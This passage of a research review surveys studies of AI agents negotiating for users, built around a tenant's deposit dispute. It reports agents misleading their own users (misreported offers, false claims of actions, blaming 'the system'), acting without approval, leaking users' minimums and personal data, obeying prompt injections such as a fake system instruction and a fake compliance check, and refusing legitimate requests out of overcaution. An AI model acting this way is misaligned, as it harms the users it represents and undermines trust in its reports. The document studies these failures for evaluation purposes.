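| Photographs of the clean flat | Yes | They strengthen her claim |
| She would like a reference | Usually | He can offer one |
| The reference is worth $400 to her | No | He can charge nearly $400 for it |
| She would consider earlier payment | Usually | He can propose a date |
| She will be overdrawn on Friday | No | He can wait until Thursday |
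| She doesn't intend to go to court | No | He has less reason to pay |
| The least she would accept | No | He can offer exactly that |

The agent can generally disclose which terms the tenant would like, but it should withhold anything that shows how badly she would fare if the talks failed or dragged on. Some facts reveal both. If her next landlord won't accept her without a reference, even casually asking this landlord for one may reveal how much she needs it. The agent could include the reference in a longer list of terms, or offer a package and let the landlord respond.

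Information that is risky to reveal before the price is settled may be safe to reveal afterwards. Yang and Nyarko give the example of a buyer who urgently needs a web domain for a product launch. If she mentions her deadline too early, the seller could use it to ask for more. Once the price is settled, she can mention it and may discover that the seller wants to finish quickly too. They also cite a study of procurement auctions by Sander Onderstal and Yang Yang, in which suppliers knew which project location the buyer valued most. Only 42% of bidders recommended that location when asked before the auction, compared with 94% of winning suppliers after it, when the price could no longer fall.

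Today's AI counterparties may be less dangerous than the table implies. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, gave language models information about the other side's preferences. The models understood it early and accurately, but did not reliably get better deals from it. Opening offers heavily influenced the final agreements, which is another reason for an agent not to weaken its user's demand before the talks begin. Still, it would be unwise to rely on counterparties failing to use what they learn. The tenant's landlord may be negotiating in person and know exactly how much he can gain from an overdraft, or he may later switch to a better model, and she can't take the information back.

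### Being told what the user really needs

A counterparty can also try to change the agent's view of its user. The landlord might write, "She's moving, so she needs money now and a good reference. I'm sure she'd rather have $1,500 today than argue about this for months." He presents his offer as being in her interests, and an agent designed to infer those interests will consider that kind of argument.

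Suppose the agent can't reach her and thinks there is a 60% chance that she needs both the cash and the reference. On the figures used earlier, it should switch only above about 71%, so it holds to the demand. If a message from the landlord raises its estimate to 80%, it accepts. But he would save about $480 whether or not she needs the reference, so he has a reason to send the message either way, and it is almost no evidence of what she needs. If the true chance is still 60%, accepting loses her $80 on average.

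With a fixed limit, the landlord gains nothing by persuading the agent that the tenant is desperate, because the agent still can't accept $1,500. The agent can pass on what he says without acting on it, which is sometimes worth doing because a counterparty may know something the agent doesn't. For example, if the tenant's next landlord has written to ask for a reference, the current landlord can forward the email, and the tenant can confirm whether she needs the reference.

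The landlord could instead argue about what the demand means. Schelling calls it casuistry when a negotiator persuades an opponent that she was never committed, or that her commitment allows something she thought it ruled out. The landlord might say that a "full" deposit always means the deposit less cleaning, so $1,850 is full payment. A literal agent is vulnerable to this too, because it has to interpret the word "full". The tenant's figure helps guard against this, and so does the principle behind it. Schelling thought a negotiator could hold to a principle or a round number more convincingly than to an arbitrary amount such as $2.07½ an hour. "The whole deposit" is easier to defend than $1,730, unless the tenant can show how she calculated that amount.

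Adding new subjects to a negotiation can also loosen a commitment. Schelling describes wage talks in which one side replaces part of a raise with benefits that are hard to value in wages. The committed side can then retreat without visibly breaking its word, and because everyone knows this, its original position is less credible. The landlord's reference letter could serve the same purpose. He may be proposing a useful trade, or looking for a way to make $1,500 seem consistent with the tenant's demand. The agent doesn't need to know which, because the tenant can decide whether the package is worth having either way.

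A narrow mandate can also protect the tenant from threats. If the landlord hints that he will write a bad reference unless she accepts $1,500, an agent authorized to discuss only the deposit cannot bargain over the reference. Schelling gives the example of trade negotiators whose instructions allow them to discuss only the tariffs on cheese and cars. The landlord could still threaten the tenant directly, though, and the restriction would also stop her agent from negotiating for a good reference.

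Simpler kinds of pressure may work less well than expected. Liu tested 17 language models against counterparties that invented deadlines or claimed a policy limited what they could pay. Neither tactic had a significant effect on how faithfully the agents represented their users. But Liu did not test whether an agent would resist a plausible story about what its own user needed.

### A firm limit with flexible terms

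Most arguments for holding firm concern the user's minimum acceptable terms, and an agent can hold to those while changing almost everything else. In Liu's simulations, counterparties walked away from a rule-based agent that never conceded anything in 97% of scenarios. That agent represented its user successfully in only 13%, mostly where no acceptable deal existed. Another agent succeeded in 92%. It kept its user's limit private and never went below it, but it shared useful evidence, asked for a supervisor when told that an offer was final, and consulted the user before accepting anything she had reserved for her own decision.

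The comparison somewhat favors the second agent, because Liu wrote that agent knowing how the scenarios worked. Liu also programmed the counterparties to leave after repeated proposals far beyond anything they could accept. The first agent's failures therefore show what happens when an agent makes an impossible demand, not when it holds to a believable limit that the other side could meet, like the $70 in the camera sale.

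The buyer can make that limit more flexible. Suppose delivery is worth $12 to him and costs the seller $4. He authorises his agent to pay $70 for the camera alone or $76 if she delivers it, and nothing higher. With delivery, the seller gains $12 instead of $10 and the buyer gains $36 instead of $30. She can see both limits and choose one, and the agent never has to reveal how much the buyer values the camera or the delivery.

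The tenant could give her agent even more flexibility by telling it to accept any offer worth at least $2,000 to her, counting early payment and a reference. But the landlord can't see how much she values those terms, so he can't tell whether the minimum is real, and he has a new reason to argue that his reference is worth more than the agent thinks. A short list of acceptable packages leaves him less to argue about. She might authorise $2,000 within a month, or $1,800 this week with a reference. He would learn from the list that she would give up $200 for faster payment and a reference, but not that she would give up $700.

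The agent may still need to consult her about trades she hasn't thought of, but then the landlord can again respond to any limit by telling the agent to ask her. She could instruct it to report any offer that contains something new, but never one that is just a lower number.

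## How do current AI agents treat their users' demands?

To judge whether an agent served its user, researchers need to know what the user wanted, and real users often can't say. Most tests therefore use invented users. Researchers decide what each outcome is worth to the user, let the agent negotiate, and check the deal and everything the agent told each side.

### What a user adds

*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu et al., 2026) compared agents that could talk to a user with agents that had only a written description of one. The study ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models, with the same model bargaining for both sides. In half the runs, neither agent had a user to talk to, and each agent's instructions contained the exact preferences of the user it represented. In the other half, one side had a user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra. That side's agent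 had to learn the user's preferences by asking, could consult the user privately before and during the talks, and needed the user's consent to close a deal.

Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average than agents without one. The gain was about 36% when a buyer and a seller haggled over a single price, and 26% when two players split $100. Seven of the eight models gained significantly, while Claude Sonnet 5 gained 1.7%, which could be chance.

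This is surprising, because the agents without a user had better information. In a smaller set of runs, Pan and colleagues also gave the exact preferences to agents with a user, and payouts hardly changed. Having a user seems to have made the agents firmer. On average, they opened with more ambitious offers, conceded in smaller steps, and made 5.0 offers per negotiation instead of 2.9. A user who took part in the opening consultation and then said only "I'll leave it to you" raised payouts by 7.0%, half of the full benefit. A user who gave that answer from the start didn't raise payouts.

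Real people may be worse coaches than GPT-5.6 Terra, which had access to the value of every outcome and could advise its agent on tactics. Results also depended on which model played the user. In the $100 game, three agents gained an average of about 11% with Claude Sonnet 5 as the user and 25% with GPT-5.6 Terra.

The two games that reward trades across issues showed no significant gain. In one run that Pan and colleagues print in full, two campers divide three packages each of food, water and firewood. A package of food is worth 4 points to the first camper, water 3 and firewood 5. For the second camper the values are 3, 4 and 5. The agents settled on two food, one water and two firewood for the first camper, worth 21 points, and the rest for the second camper, worth 16. Swapping the first camper's water for the second camper's food would have gained each of them a point. The first camper's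 user had told the agent that water was the best thing to give up, but the agent took the other side's proposal to the user without trying the swap, and the user approved it as a strong bundle.

Pan and colleagues cite Richard Klimoski and Ronald Ash's *Accountability and negotiator behavior* (1974) and Orly Ben-Yoav and Dean Pruitt's *Accountability to constituents* (1984) as evidence that human representatives bargain differently when the people they represent are involved. Ben-Yoav and Pruitt call accountability "a two-edged sword" in their subtitle. That description would also suit the agents, because having a user made them tougher, which helped when there was only money to divide but not when they needed to find a trade. The causes may be quite different, though. A union negotiator who gives way can lose the members' trust, but a language model has no such position to protect. Pan and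 colleagues don't claim to know why a user changes its behaviour.

### A target that became a minimum

Agents with a user were also more likely to overstate the user's demands. Pan and colleagues call it preference hardening when an agent presents a user's flexible wish to the counterparty as a fixed requirement. This occurred in 17.4% of runs with a user and 2.9% of runs without one. One user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and warned the agent not to make it any stricter, but the agent still told the counterparty that the figure was "non-negotiable".

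Negotiators have long presented preferences as fixed limits, and Pan and colleagues don't count this "preference hardening" as misconduct. A fixed limit can win a better price when the other side believes it. In these runs, however, preference hardening had a correlation of only 0.08 with what the agent earned, compared with 0.39 for the size of the opening offer.

It can also lose the user a deal. Suppose the tenant tells her agent that she would like her deposit by Friday but that Monday would do, and the agent tells the landlord that Friday is non-negotiable. A landlord who can't get the money before Monday may give up on early payment and go back to offering $2,000 in three months. The tenant may never find out that her agent ruled out Monday, because she hears only the agent's account of the talks.

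### What agents tell their own users

In 14.3% of runs with a user, the agent misled the user at least once. It misreported an offer or left out an important alternative in 13.0% of runs, claimed to have done something it hadn't in 3.3%, and pressed the user to hurry for no reason in 2.5%. The rates varied widely between models.

| Model | Change in payout with a user | Runs in which it misled its user |
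|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +19.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +1.7% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | +16.6% | 15.9% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | +15.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | +17.6% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +16.7% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +13.3% | 3.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +9.6% | 1.6% |

Across all the runs, agents that misled their users earned no more than agents that didn't. Much of this misleading behavior looks like error followed by a poor excuse. In one game, the other side offered an agent's user two hats, but the agent reported the offer as two hats and a ball. The user told it to accept. The agent's private reasoning shows that it then noticed the mistake, but its next message blamed "the system" for asking the user to confirm different terms.

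Even when users said nothing except "I'll leave it to you," agents misled them in 8.6% of runs. One agent told such a user it would make a counteroffer, but accepted the other side's proposal instead and again blamed the system.

These results weaken the case for an asking agent, because that case depends on the agent describing the offer correctly. Suppose the landlord says he will think about writing a reference, and the agent tells the tenant that he has promised one. If she says yes, she has agreed to a deal the landlord never offered. This kind of error would be rare with GPT-5.6 Terra, but with Claude Haiku 4.5 the tenant could expect something like it in half of her negotiations.

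In the smaller set of runs, removing the user's final consent cut the rate of misleading statements from 13.4% to 4.3%. An agent that doesn't have to report a deal has fewer chances to misreport one, so the drop doesn't mean that users are better off without the consent step. That step protected the user in the game with the hats. The software attached the actual terms to the request, and the user saw that the ball was missing and refused. Letting users read the whole negotiation didn't make the agents more accurate, although it would let an attentive user catch misleading statements.

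The counts are based on labels from another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a sample of 20 runs, its labels agreed well but not perfectly with one researcher's, so the smaller differences between models may not be real.

### Keeping a limit and keeping it secret

Liu tested how well agents respect users' numerical limits, using 1,764 scenarios and duties taken from the agency law that binds human representatives. Each user gave the agent two figures. If the tenant's were $1,900 and $1,500, her agent could accept $1,900 or more without asking her, would have to ask about anything in between, and could never accept less than $1,500. Some users also had documents that the agent needed permission to share. In 30% of situations, the user raised the minimum after the talks had begun. In 10% of scenarios, no acceptable deal existed and the agent was supposed to walk away.

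Liu counted a negotiation as a faithful success only if the agent reached the right outcome without going below the minimum, exceeding its authority or revealing something confidential. On the 1,435 scenarios in the final test, the success rates of 17 language models ranged from 6% to 75%. Of the 13,755 agreements they reached, 48% breached at least one duty. Even the most faithful model, Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B, breached at least one duty in 18% of its agreements. A user who checked only whether her agent reached a deal would not notice these breaches.

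All 17 models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and Liu turned off or reduced their step-by-step reasoning. The study included no frontier models, so its results can't show how often the best commercial agents fail in these ways.

The models were much better at sticking to the user's minimum than at concealing it. They agreed to less than the minimum in 1% to 26% of negotiations, depending on the model, and revealed it to the counterparty in 2% to 80%. Gemma-4-26B-A4B, for example, revealed it while negotiating a credit from an internet provider. After the provider opened with $140, the agent asked for $165 and warned that its client would file a complaint with the state unless they agreed on at least $145. The threat was reasonable enough, but it gave away the client's minimum, and the client got exactly $145.

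Liu measured the effect of a sentence stating the user's minimum by running the same agent with and without it. A deal scored 0 if it only met the minimum and 1 if it was the best that a faithful agent could have reached. A careful rule-based agent averaged 0.70 without the sentence and zero with it. For a tenant whose minimum is $1,500 and whose best possible result is $2,000, the average would fall from $1,850 to $1,500.

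The score fell to zero because Liu scripted the counterparty to offer exactly the minimum as soon as it heard the figure and then refuse to move. Liu acknowledges that this is harsher than today's AI counterparties, many of which fail to exploit what they learn. The same sentence lowered two small language models' scores by about 0.3 on this scale, in negotiations that ended in a deal with or without it and where the model hadn't already revealed the figure. These models faced the same script, so the drop is probably also larger than it would be against today's AI counterparties.

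Agents also acted without required approval in 2% to 23% of negotiations. When a user raised the minimum partway through, 13% of the agreements that followed met only the old minimum.

### Agents that guard secrets from their own users

Stricter instructions about secrecy can make an agent useless to the person it works for. Li and Shi built their test, PrincipalBench, so that an agent couldn't do well by refusing everything. Some of its 75 items are ordinary requests from the user, such as summarizing her own notes, which an agent can fail only by refusing.

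The 13 models Li and Shi tested split into two groups, with one model in between. Nine failed in fewer than 20% of runs, through a mixture of leaks and needless refusals. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B failed in 54%, 71% and 75% of runs, almost always by refusing something legitimate rather than by leaking anything. Li and Shi didn't check how often the same models refuse ordinary requests when there is no counterparty, so these three may simply be cautious about everything.

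Li and Shi also wrote seven loyalty rules for agents, beginning with the principle that the counterparty is a stranger whose claims nobody can verify. The rules helped some of the nine and did nothing for the three. They also caused a new kind of failure, in which an agent mistook its own user for the counterparty and refused the request. This happened on nine of 12 requests chosen to test for it. Labelling each message with its sender reduced the refusals to three. Liu gave the same rules to another model, Qwen3.5-9B. The model committed fewer breaches but also served its users faithfully less often, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59% to 26%.

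Anthropic ran into a similar trade-off, according to its report on Claude Opus 4.8, which Li and Shi quote. The company had trained the previous version, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, and found that this training contributed to dishonest behaviour. It left this training out of Opus 4.8, which was more honest but also easier to scam and worse at negotiating good deals.

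Li and Shi believe the trade-off between leaking and refusing is structural, because none of their five attempts to avoid it worked. Most of those attempts used small models and at most a few hundred training examples, so it seems too early to rule out a better method.

### Finished tasks and poor deals

An agent can respect every limit and keep every secret but still do badly for its user. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026), GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scheduled meetings and bought products for simulated users. They almost always completed the task. Microsoft scored each result from 0, the acceptable outcome the counterparty liked best, to 1, the one the user liked best. In the purchases, all four models scored at or near zero. If a buyer values a camera at $100 and the seller would accept $60, a score of zero means the buyer pays $100.

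One explanation is that the agents treated the purchase as the goal and the user's maximum as permission to spend that much. That fits GPT-4.1, which neither gathered information nor pressed for a better price in 95% of purchases. It doesn't fit the other three, which negotiated competently, as measured against a simple rule-based advocate, but still got poor results in roughly 90% of purchases. Telling the agents to work for the best possible outcome raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.12 in purchases and 0.21 in scheduling, but barely affected GPT-4.1's.

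The seller in these purchases always spoke first and always asked for more than the buyer's maximum. Cosentino and colleagues found that opening figures like these strongly influence language models. They had two copies of an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, negotiate ten terms of a car purchase, with priorities that varied at random. The final price followed the first price either side proposed, and had little to do with how much the buyer or the seller cared about price. Explaining how badly she needs the money would do the tenant little good if her agent then bargains around whatever figure the landlord names first.

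In some of the negotiations, Cosentino and colleagues also gave one side a ranked list of the other side's priorities. The table shows the average result for each side, where 0 is as bad as walking away and 1 is ideal.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | Talks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
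| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

The buyer gained from the seller's knowledge of what the buyer wanted, and the seller, if anything, lost, even though a seller with that knowledge should be able to charge for it. The sellers' reasoning shows that they understood the list, and they used it to decide what to concede. When the two sides wanted different models or interiors, sellers who gave up their own preference ended with almost the same price as sellers who got their way.

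Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to name something they would concede and something they wanted in return before each offer, which is close to the standard advice on logrolling. The individual offers looked more sensible, but the deals came no closer to the best available trades. The share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 20% among agents that knew each other's priorities. DeepSeek-R1 behaved similarly. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at this, although GPT-5.6 Luna missed a simple swap when it played both campers in 2026.

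### Warm agents and ruthless ones

Users who hear that agents give too much away may want a ruthless one. The competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues offers the most evidence on ruthless agents. Its fuller version covers 180,098 negotiations between agents whose instructions came from 278 people. GPT-4.5 rated how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth (friendliness and sympathy for the other side's needs) and dominance (firmness and pressing one's own needs).

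Across all negotiations, warm agents earned more than cold ones because they reached deals more often. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned less and dominant agents earned more. For example, a warm agent that closes a $500 deal in nine of ten negotiations would average $450 per negotiation, while a dominant agent that closes a $600 deal in six of ten would average $360.

That comparison assumes the tenant gets nothing if talks fail. If she could go to small-claims court instead and expects $400 from it after costs, the averages become $490 for the warm agent and $520 for the dominant one. The right manner therefore depends partly on her best alternative to a deal, which her demand doesn't reveal, and on the landlord's. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side's alternatives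 are so poor that it will keep negotiating however badly the other behaves.

Agents could be warm without giving way. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "Therapist 2.0", whose instructions were to build rapport above all else and then use whatever it learned to get as much value as possible from the deal. It did well on nearly every measure. Another agent, "The Art of the Deal", whose author told it that only winning mattered, did poorly because other agents kept walking away.

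People who write friendly instructions may also write better ones, so the competition can't prove that warmth caused the difference. Instructions to bargain hard made no clear difference in Anthropic's Project Deal.

Agents may not adapt how they negotiate to the user's circumstances. *LLM Rationalis?*, a 2025 study by Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, compared four language models with human negotiators, including in six scenarios where one side had more power. The humans adapted to the situation, but the models opened at an extreme and held to fixed points regardless of how strong their position was. An agent like that would bargain in much the same way for a tenant with a good court claim as for one with none.

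### Too literal, too free, or neither

An agent can be too literal, following the user's words in a way that defeats their purpose, or too free, making a decision that the user kept for herself. Many of the failures in these tests fit neither description.

| Failure | What it might look like for the tenant | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Applying a secrecy rule to the user | The agent won't tell her what the landlord has offered | Too literal |
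| Settling at the limit without bargaining | She would take $1,500, so it accepts the first offer of $1,500 | Too literal |
| Acting without required approval | It accepts $1,700, which she wanted to decide herself | Too free |
| Preference hardening | It rules out Monday when she would have accepted Monday | Too free |
| Revealing the minimum | It tells the landlord that she won't go below $1,500 | Neither |
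| Misreporting an offer | It tells her that he has promised a reference when he hasn't | Neither |
| Conceding for nothing | It agrees to repaint the flat and asks for no extra days | Neither |

In preference hardening, the user expresses a wish and the agent turns it into a condition without asking her. Although the agent then sticks rigidly to a demand, this is not a literal failure, because the user never made that demand.

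Agents also sometimes follow the counterparty's instructions. In the MIT competition, an agent called "Inject+Voss" sent its opponents what looked like a system instruction to list their planned offers, from opening to final, and told them it wouldn't see the answers. It was among the best agents at claiming value. In Liu's scenarios, when the counterparty's messages contained hidden instructions, models followed them in 5% to 57% of negotiations. One model gave out a customer's passport number and home address in response to a message presented as an automated compliance check.

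The failures in the last group would remain even if an agent understood its user completely. An agent that knew what early payment and a reference were worth to the tenant could still reveal her minimum to the landlord or misreport his offer to her. Inferring a user's interests more accurately would help with the other failures only if the agent also knew which decisions weren't its own to make. *Loyal Agents* (2026), a study of how to train agents to protect their principals, argues that earlier research had not addressed a user's gains and the protection of her secrets together when the other side applies pressure.

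None of these tests includes a problem like the tenant's, in which a user demands one thing but needs another that she hasn't mentioned. The simulated users had fixed preferences and knew them exactly. Pan and colleagues passed over a PrincipalBench scenario that involved the timing of a payment, because such terms are hard to score. They also counted it as misbehaviour when an agent brought up terms from outside the game, such as a lower hourly rate in return for follow-on work. That is fair in a game where the extra work can't happen. But in the deposit dispute, the reference letter is also an outside term, and an agent that asked the landlord for one would have lost marks.

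## Which arrangements serve interests and leave the decision with the user?

An agent that understands the tenant's interests can still make a decision she wanted to make herself, but if it asks her about everything, she does most of the bargaining. She could instead use the agent only for advice, have it secure what she demanded and then look for something better, or let it handle some offers alone and bring her the rest. Experiments published in 2026 tested the first two arrangements with real people, while the evidence on the third comes mostly from simulations.

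### Adviser, coach or delegate

In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people bargained in groups of three. Each player held coloured chips and knew only what the chips were worth to them. On every turn one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the computer chose one of them at random to make the trade. A game lasted nine turns, and players earned a bonus based on how much their holdings had gained in value.

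Everyone played three games in random order, each with a different kind of help from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The adviser recommended a move, which the player could submit, change or ignore. The coach commented on a move the player had already drafted. The delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it. In all three games, players chose on each turn whether to use the help.

| Help available | Players who would choose it again | Change in the group's gains, in points |
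|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | +0.6 |
| Coach | 15% | +2.6 |
| Delegate | 19% | +8.4 |

The remaining 21% wanted no AI. The points are percentages of the most a group could have gained, and groups of people without AI had reached 53.7% of that maximum. The delegate's effect is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.033), but not after correcting for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10). The human-only groups also came from an earlier study. The model took about 10 seconds of each 60-second turn to respond, which left players with an adviser or coach less time to think, while the delegate simply acted.

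Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to a "human filter". Players who asked the adviser for a proposal changed it 29% of the time, more often to a smaller trade than to a larger one. Players with a coach kept their original decision to accept or decline 96% of the time, even when the coach recommended the opposite.

But changes to the adviser's proposals explain little of the gap. Accepted trades that began with AI help were about as common with an adviser as with a delegate (158 and 160) and almost as valuable (3.20 and 3.29 on average). The trades that players proposed by themselves differed much more, with 157 in the adviser games, worth 2.68 each on average, and 186 in the delegate games, worth 3.11. This difference accounts for almost nine-tenths of the gap in total value. Zhu and colleagues think the delegate's bolder offers improved the trades available to everyone, but they acknowledge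 that better players may have chosen to propose trades themselves. If so, the delegate may have helped partly by taking over turns that weaker players would have played badly.

### Should users get the help they prefer?

People in this experiment could choose on every turn whether to use the delegate, so the results can't show what would happen if they had no choice. The results therefore aren't enough to conclude that developers should give people delegates regardless of what they say they want.

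The small sums involved also make the preference for an adviser seem more reasonable. Access to a delegate raised an individual's gains by an estimated 0.028, from 0.179 in the human-only games, and even that increase could be due to chance. On the average bonus of $4.50, it comes to roughly 70 cents. One player who preferred the adviser liked that "I still have full control", and many people would give up 70 cents to keep that control.

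The players also didn't know when they chose that the model tended to outperform people, because the researchers deliberately left this out of the instructions. Zhu and colleagues suggest showing users an agent's record after they have some experience with the agent. A tenant who still wanted an adviser after seeing the record would be making an informed choice, and a developer would have little reason to overrule her.

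In the chip game, a player who overruled the model usually lost money and gained nothing the researchers measured. But the tenant might overrule her agent because she wants her landlord to admit that she left the flat in good order. Zhu and colleagues similarly note that the even swaps people favour earn less but may show others that a player is fair.

Players used the delegate for 49% of their proposals but only 26% of their responses to other people's proposals. This suggests that in the deposit dispute, it would be sensible for the agent to look for terms and the tenant to decide whether to accept them. The agent's advice can also cause trouble if the tenant already has a lawyer, since lawyers told Law360 that clients who use AI second-guess them more often.

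Zhu and colleagues propose a compromise in which the agent gives the user a "veto window". It would show her a deal and its reasons, wait for a set time, and go ahead unless she objected. If she replies in time, this works the same way as asking for her approval. But suppose the agent intends to accept $1,500 this week with a reference, and the tenant misses the message. The veto window gives her that deal, whereas an agent that needed her approval would keep demanding the $2,000. The window is therefore better for her only if the agent is more than about 71% sure that she needs both the money now and the reference, which is the same threshold as for switching to that deal when it can't ask her. An American lawyer couldn't treat a client's silence as permission to settle.

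### Settling first and improving the deal later

Howard Raiffa, a professor of managerial economics at Harvard, suggested a different sequence in *Post-settlement settlements* (1985). The parties first negotiate a deal as usual. A neutral third party then talks to each of them separately, learns what they care about, and proposes a revised deal. The revision replaces the original only if both accept it. Weiss describes a simpler version in *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?* Before carrying out the agreement, the parties ask each other whether they can improve it.

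The first deal should make people more willing to talk, since a buyer who mentions her deadline after the price is settled can refuse any revision that raises the price. Yang and Nyarko acknowledge that a pessimist could see the second stage as just another negotiation in which both sides have a better fallback. They cite evidence that a better fallback may not make people more open and may even make them less so. They also cite Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay (2010), who showed that adding a mediator doesn't in itself give rational parties a reason to disclose.

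*When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026) gives a more hopeful result for one class of mathematical models, in which people report private information to a mediator, who recommends an action to each of them. If everyone has good reason to report truthfully and follow the recommendations, each person expects to do at least as well as she would without communication, whatever her private information. To see why, suppose she gives the mediator a random report instead. On average, the others act as they would have without any information, and she can still use her own recommendation to respond to them, so she expects to lose nothing. She has good reason to be honest only if honesty is at least as good for her as a random report, so she can't expect to lose by being honest either. But the result doesn't guarantee that every dispute has an arrangement in which people want to tell the truth.

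The deposit dispute shows why they might not. Suppose the tenant has settled for $2,000 in three months, and the landlord could pay any amount this week. Being paid this week is worth $300 to her and a reference is worth $400, while writing the reference would take $20 worth of his time. Any payment between $1,300 and $1,980 this week, with a reference, would leave both of them better off. If the go-between knows this and splits the $680 gain equally, it will propose that he pay $1,640 this week and write the reference.

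She can gain another $150 by telling the go-between that the reference letter is worth only $100 to her. It then calculates that she needs at least $1,600 and proposes $1,790. If the landlord exaggerates and says the letter would be $500 of trouble for him, it appears to be more trouble than it is worth to her. The go-between then leaves it out and proposes only an earlier payment, and they lose the $380 that the letter would have added to their joint gain. The first settlement protects both of them from ending up worse off, but they still have a reason to lie about how much they would gain from a change.

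The protection is nonetheless valuable to the tenant. If she needs neither quick cash nor a reference, she turns down the revision and still gets her $2,000. The agent can therefore follow her demand literally in the first round, and if it misjudges her interests in the second, she loses little more than the time it takes to say no.

### Early trials

When the first computer systems offered a second round of talks after a deal, the deal rarely improved. Rangaswamy and Shell (1997), in *Using computers to realize joint gains in negotiations*, tested a program called Negotiation Assistant, which had people put numbers on their preferences and helped them compare offers. In a simulated sale, 29 of the 68 pairs who used it reached an integrative deal, compared with 4 of the 34 who negotiated in person or by email. The second round contributed little to this result. Yang and Nyarko report that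 14 pairs entered it with a deal they could have improved, six of them reopened the talks, and three got a better deal.

In *Why can't we settle again?*, Gettinger, Filzmoser and Köszegi (2016) studied the same stage on Inspire, a negotiation website, where people bargained over a contract for bicycle parts. Of 163 pairs whose deal could be improved, 52 tried again and 21 succeeded.

In both studies, most pairs never reopened the deal. Of those that did, about half improved it in the first study and two in five in the second. Participants in the 1997 study said that returning to the talks revived the unpleasant part of bargaining. The programs also based their suggestions on preferences that people had stated before they negotiated. Some people had changed their minds by the end, and Inspire didn't let them update their answers.

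### A language model as go-between

Yang and Nyarko gave this work to a language model. In January 2026 they recruited 344 people to negotiate in pairs over a fictional web domain. In the scenario, a geography teacher had bought the domain by mistake and a small business owner wanted it. The pairs chatted by text and could make binding offers on price and other terms. Each person received $3 and could earn up to $3 more, depending on how good the whole agreement was for them.

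In the control group, the first agreement was final. In the other group, GPT-4.1 then interviewed the buyer and the seller separately for three minutes each. It had read their agreement and chat but not their confidential instructions, though the buyer and seller could paste in whatever they wanted to share. A second copy of the model used both interviews to draft a new agreement, and each person privately accepted or rejected it.

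Both people accepted the new agreement in 65 of 75 pairs. In nine pairs only one accepted, and in one pair neither did. The price stayed the same in 73 pairs and fell in the other two. Only 12 of the original agreements contained any term besides price, but all 75 revisions did. Seventy revisions covered the timing or method of payment, and 65 covered the transfer of the domain and its fees.

| Average rating from 1 to 7 | No second round | Second round |
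|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the agreement | 4.90 | 5.64 |
| Agreement is fair to both sides | 4.84 | 5.55 |
| Satisfied with the process | 5.20 | 5.84 |
| Other side is probably satisfied | 5.64 | 5.99 |
| Agreement is clear and easy to carry out | 6.17 | 6.21 |

All the differences except the last are statistically significant. The ratings come from the 319 people who reached a deal and completed the survey.

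### What acceptance proves

Yang and Nyarko conclude from the acceptances that the model routinely found Pareto improvements. That would follow if people could tell which changes left them no worse off and accepted only those. But the researchers had told participants that the AI looked for "win-win" improvements and that their bonus depended on terms as well as price. Someone who had spent a few minutes with an unfamiliar case might reasonably accept a longer, more professional-looking contract on that basis.

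Nobody scored the agreements behind the 65 acceptances to check whether they were improvements. In the bicycle-parts negotiations, the researchers knew what each deal was worth to each side, so the 21 improvements were real by that measure. The two counts therefore can't be compared directly. The model also interviewed every pair in its group, while pairs in the earlier studies had to choose to reopen their deal.

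The satisfaction ratings have a similar weakness, which Yang and Nyarko acknowledge. The control group had no interview, so some of the difference may come from the attention of being interviewed, or from being offered something labelled as a win for both sides. A control group that had the same interview but kept its original deal would help separate these explanations. If the new terms mainly settled practical details, the revised agreements might also have seemed clearer. Clarity ratings barely changed, but they were already above 6 out of 7 and had little room to rise.

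The interviews show why it is worth asking users before adding a term. Public recognition or promotion came up in 109 of 152 interviews, but only 29 of the 105 people who took a clear position on it wanted it without reservation. The interviewer had instructions to suggest possible terms, so it probably raised the subject itself in many cases. A model that added recognition to every contract as a friendly extra would have been wrong most of the time.

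With the price fixed in Yang and Nyarko's study, people had less reason to understate what a new term was worth to them, because the go-between wasn't going to charge them for it. In the deposit dispute, however, the tenant's best deal requires her to accept a smaller payment. A go-between that left the $2,000 alone could still propose adding the reference, but the landlord would spend $20 worth of his time and get nothing in return, though he might agree out of goodwill. The results show that people will accept extra terms around a settled price, but not whether they would reopen the price to make a larger trade.

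### Mediation before there is a deal

Raiffa's method requires a first agreement. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested a mediator that joins while the two sides are still arguing. In their experiment, 164 people each played an online seller, and GPT-4o played a customer who wanted a refund for a basketball jersey. Each side had posted a negative review of the other, and they could also bargain over apologies. GPT-5 mediated some disputes, an untrained person mediated others, and the rest had no mediator.

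| Mediator | Disputes that ended without a deal |
|---|---|
| AI | 26 of 55 (47%) |
| None | 32 of 59 (54%) |
| Untrained person | 29 of 50 (58%) |

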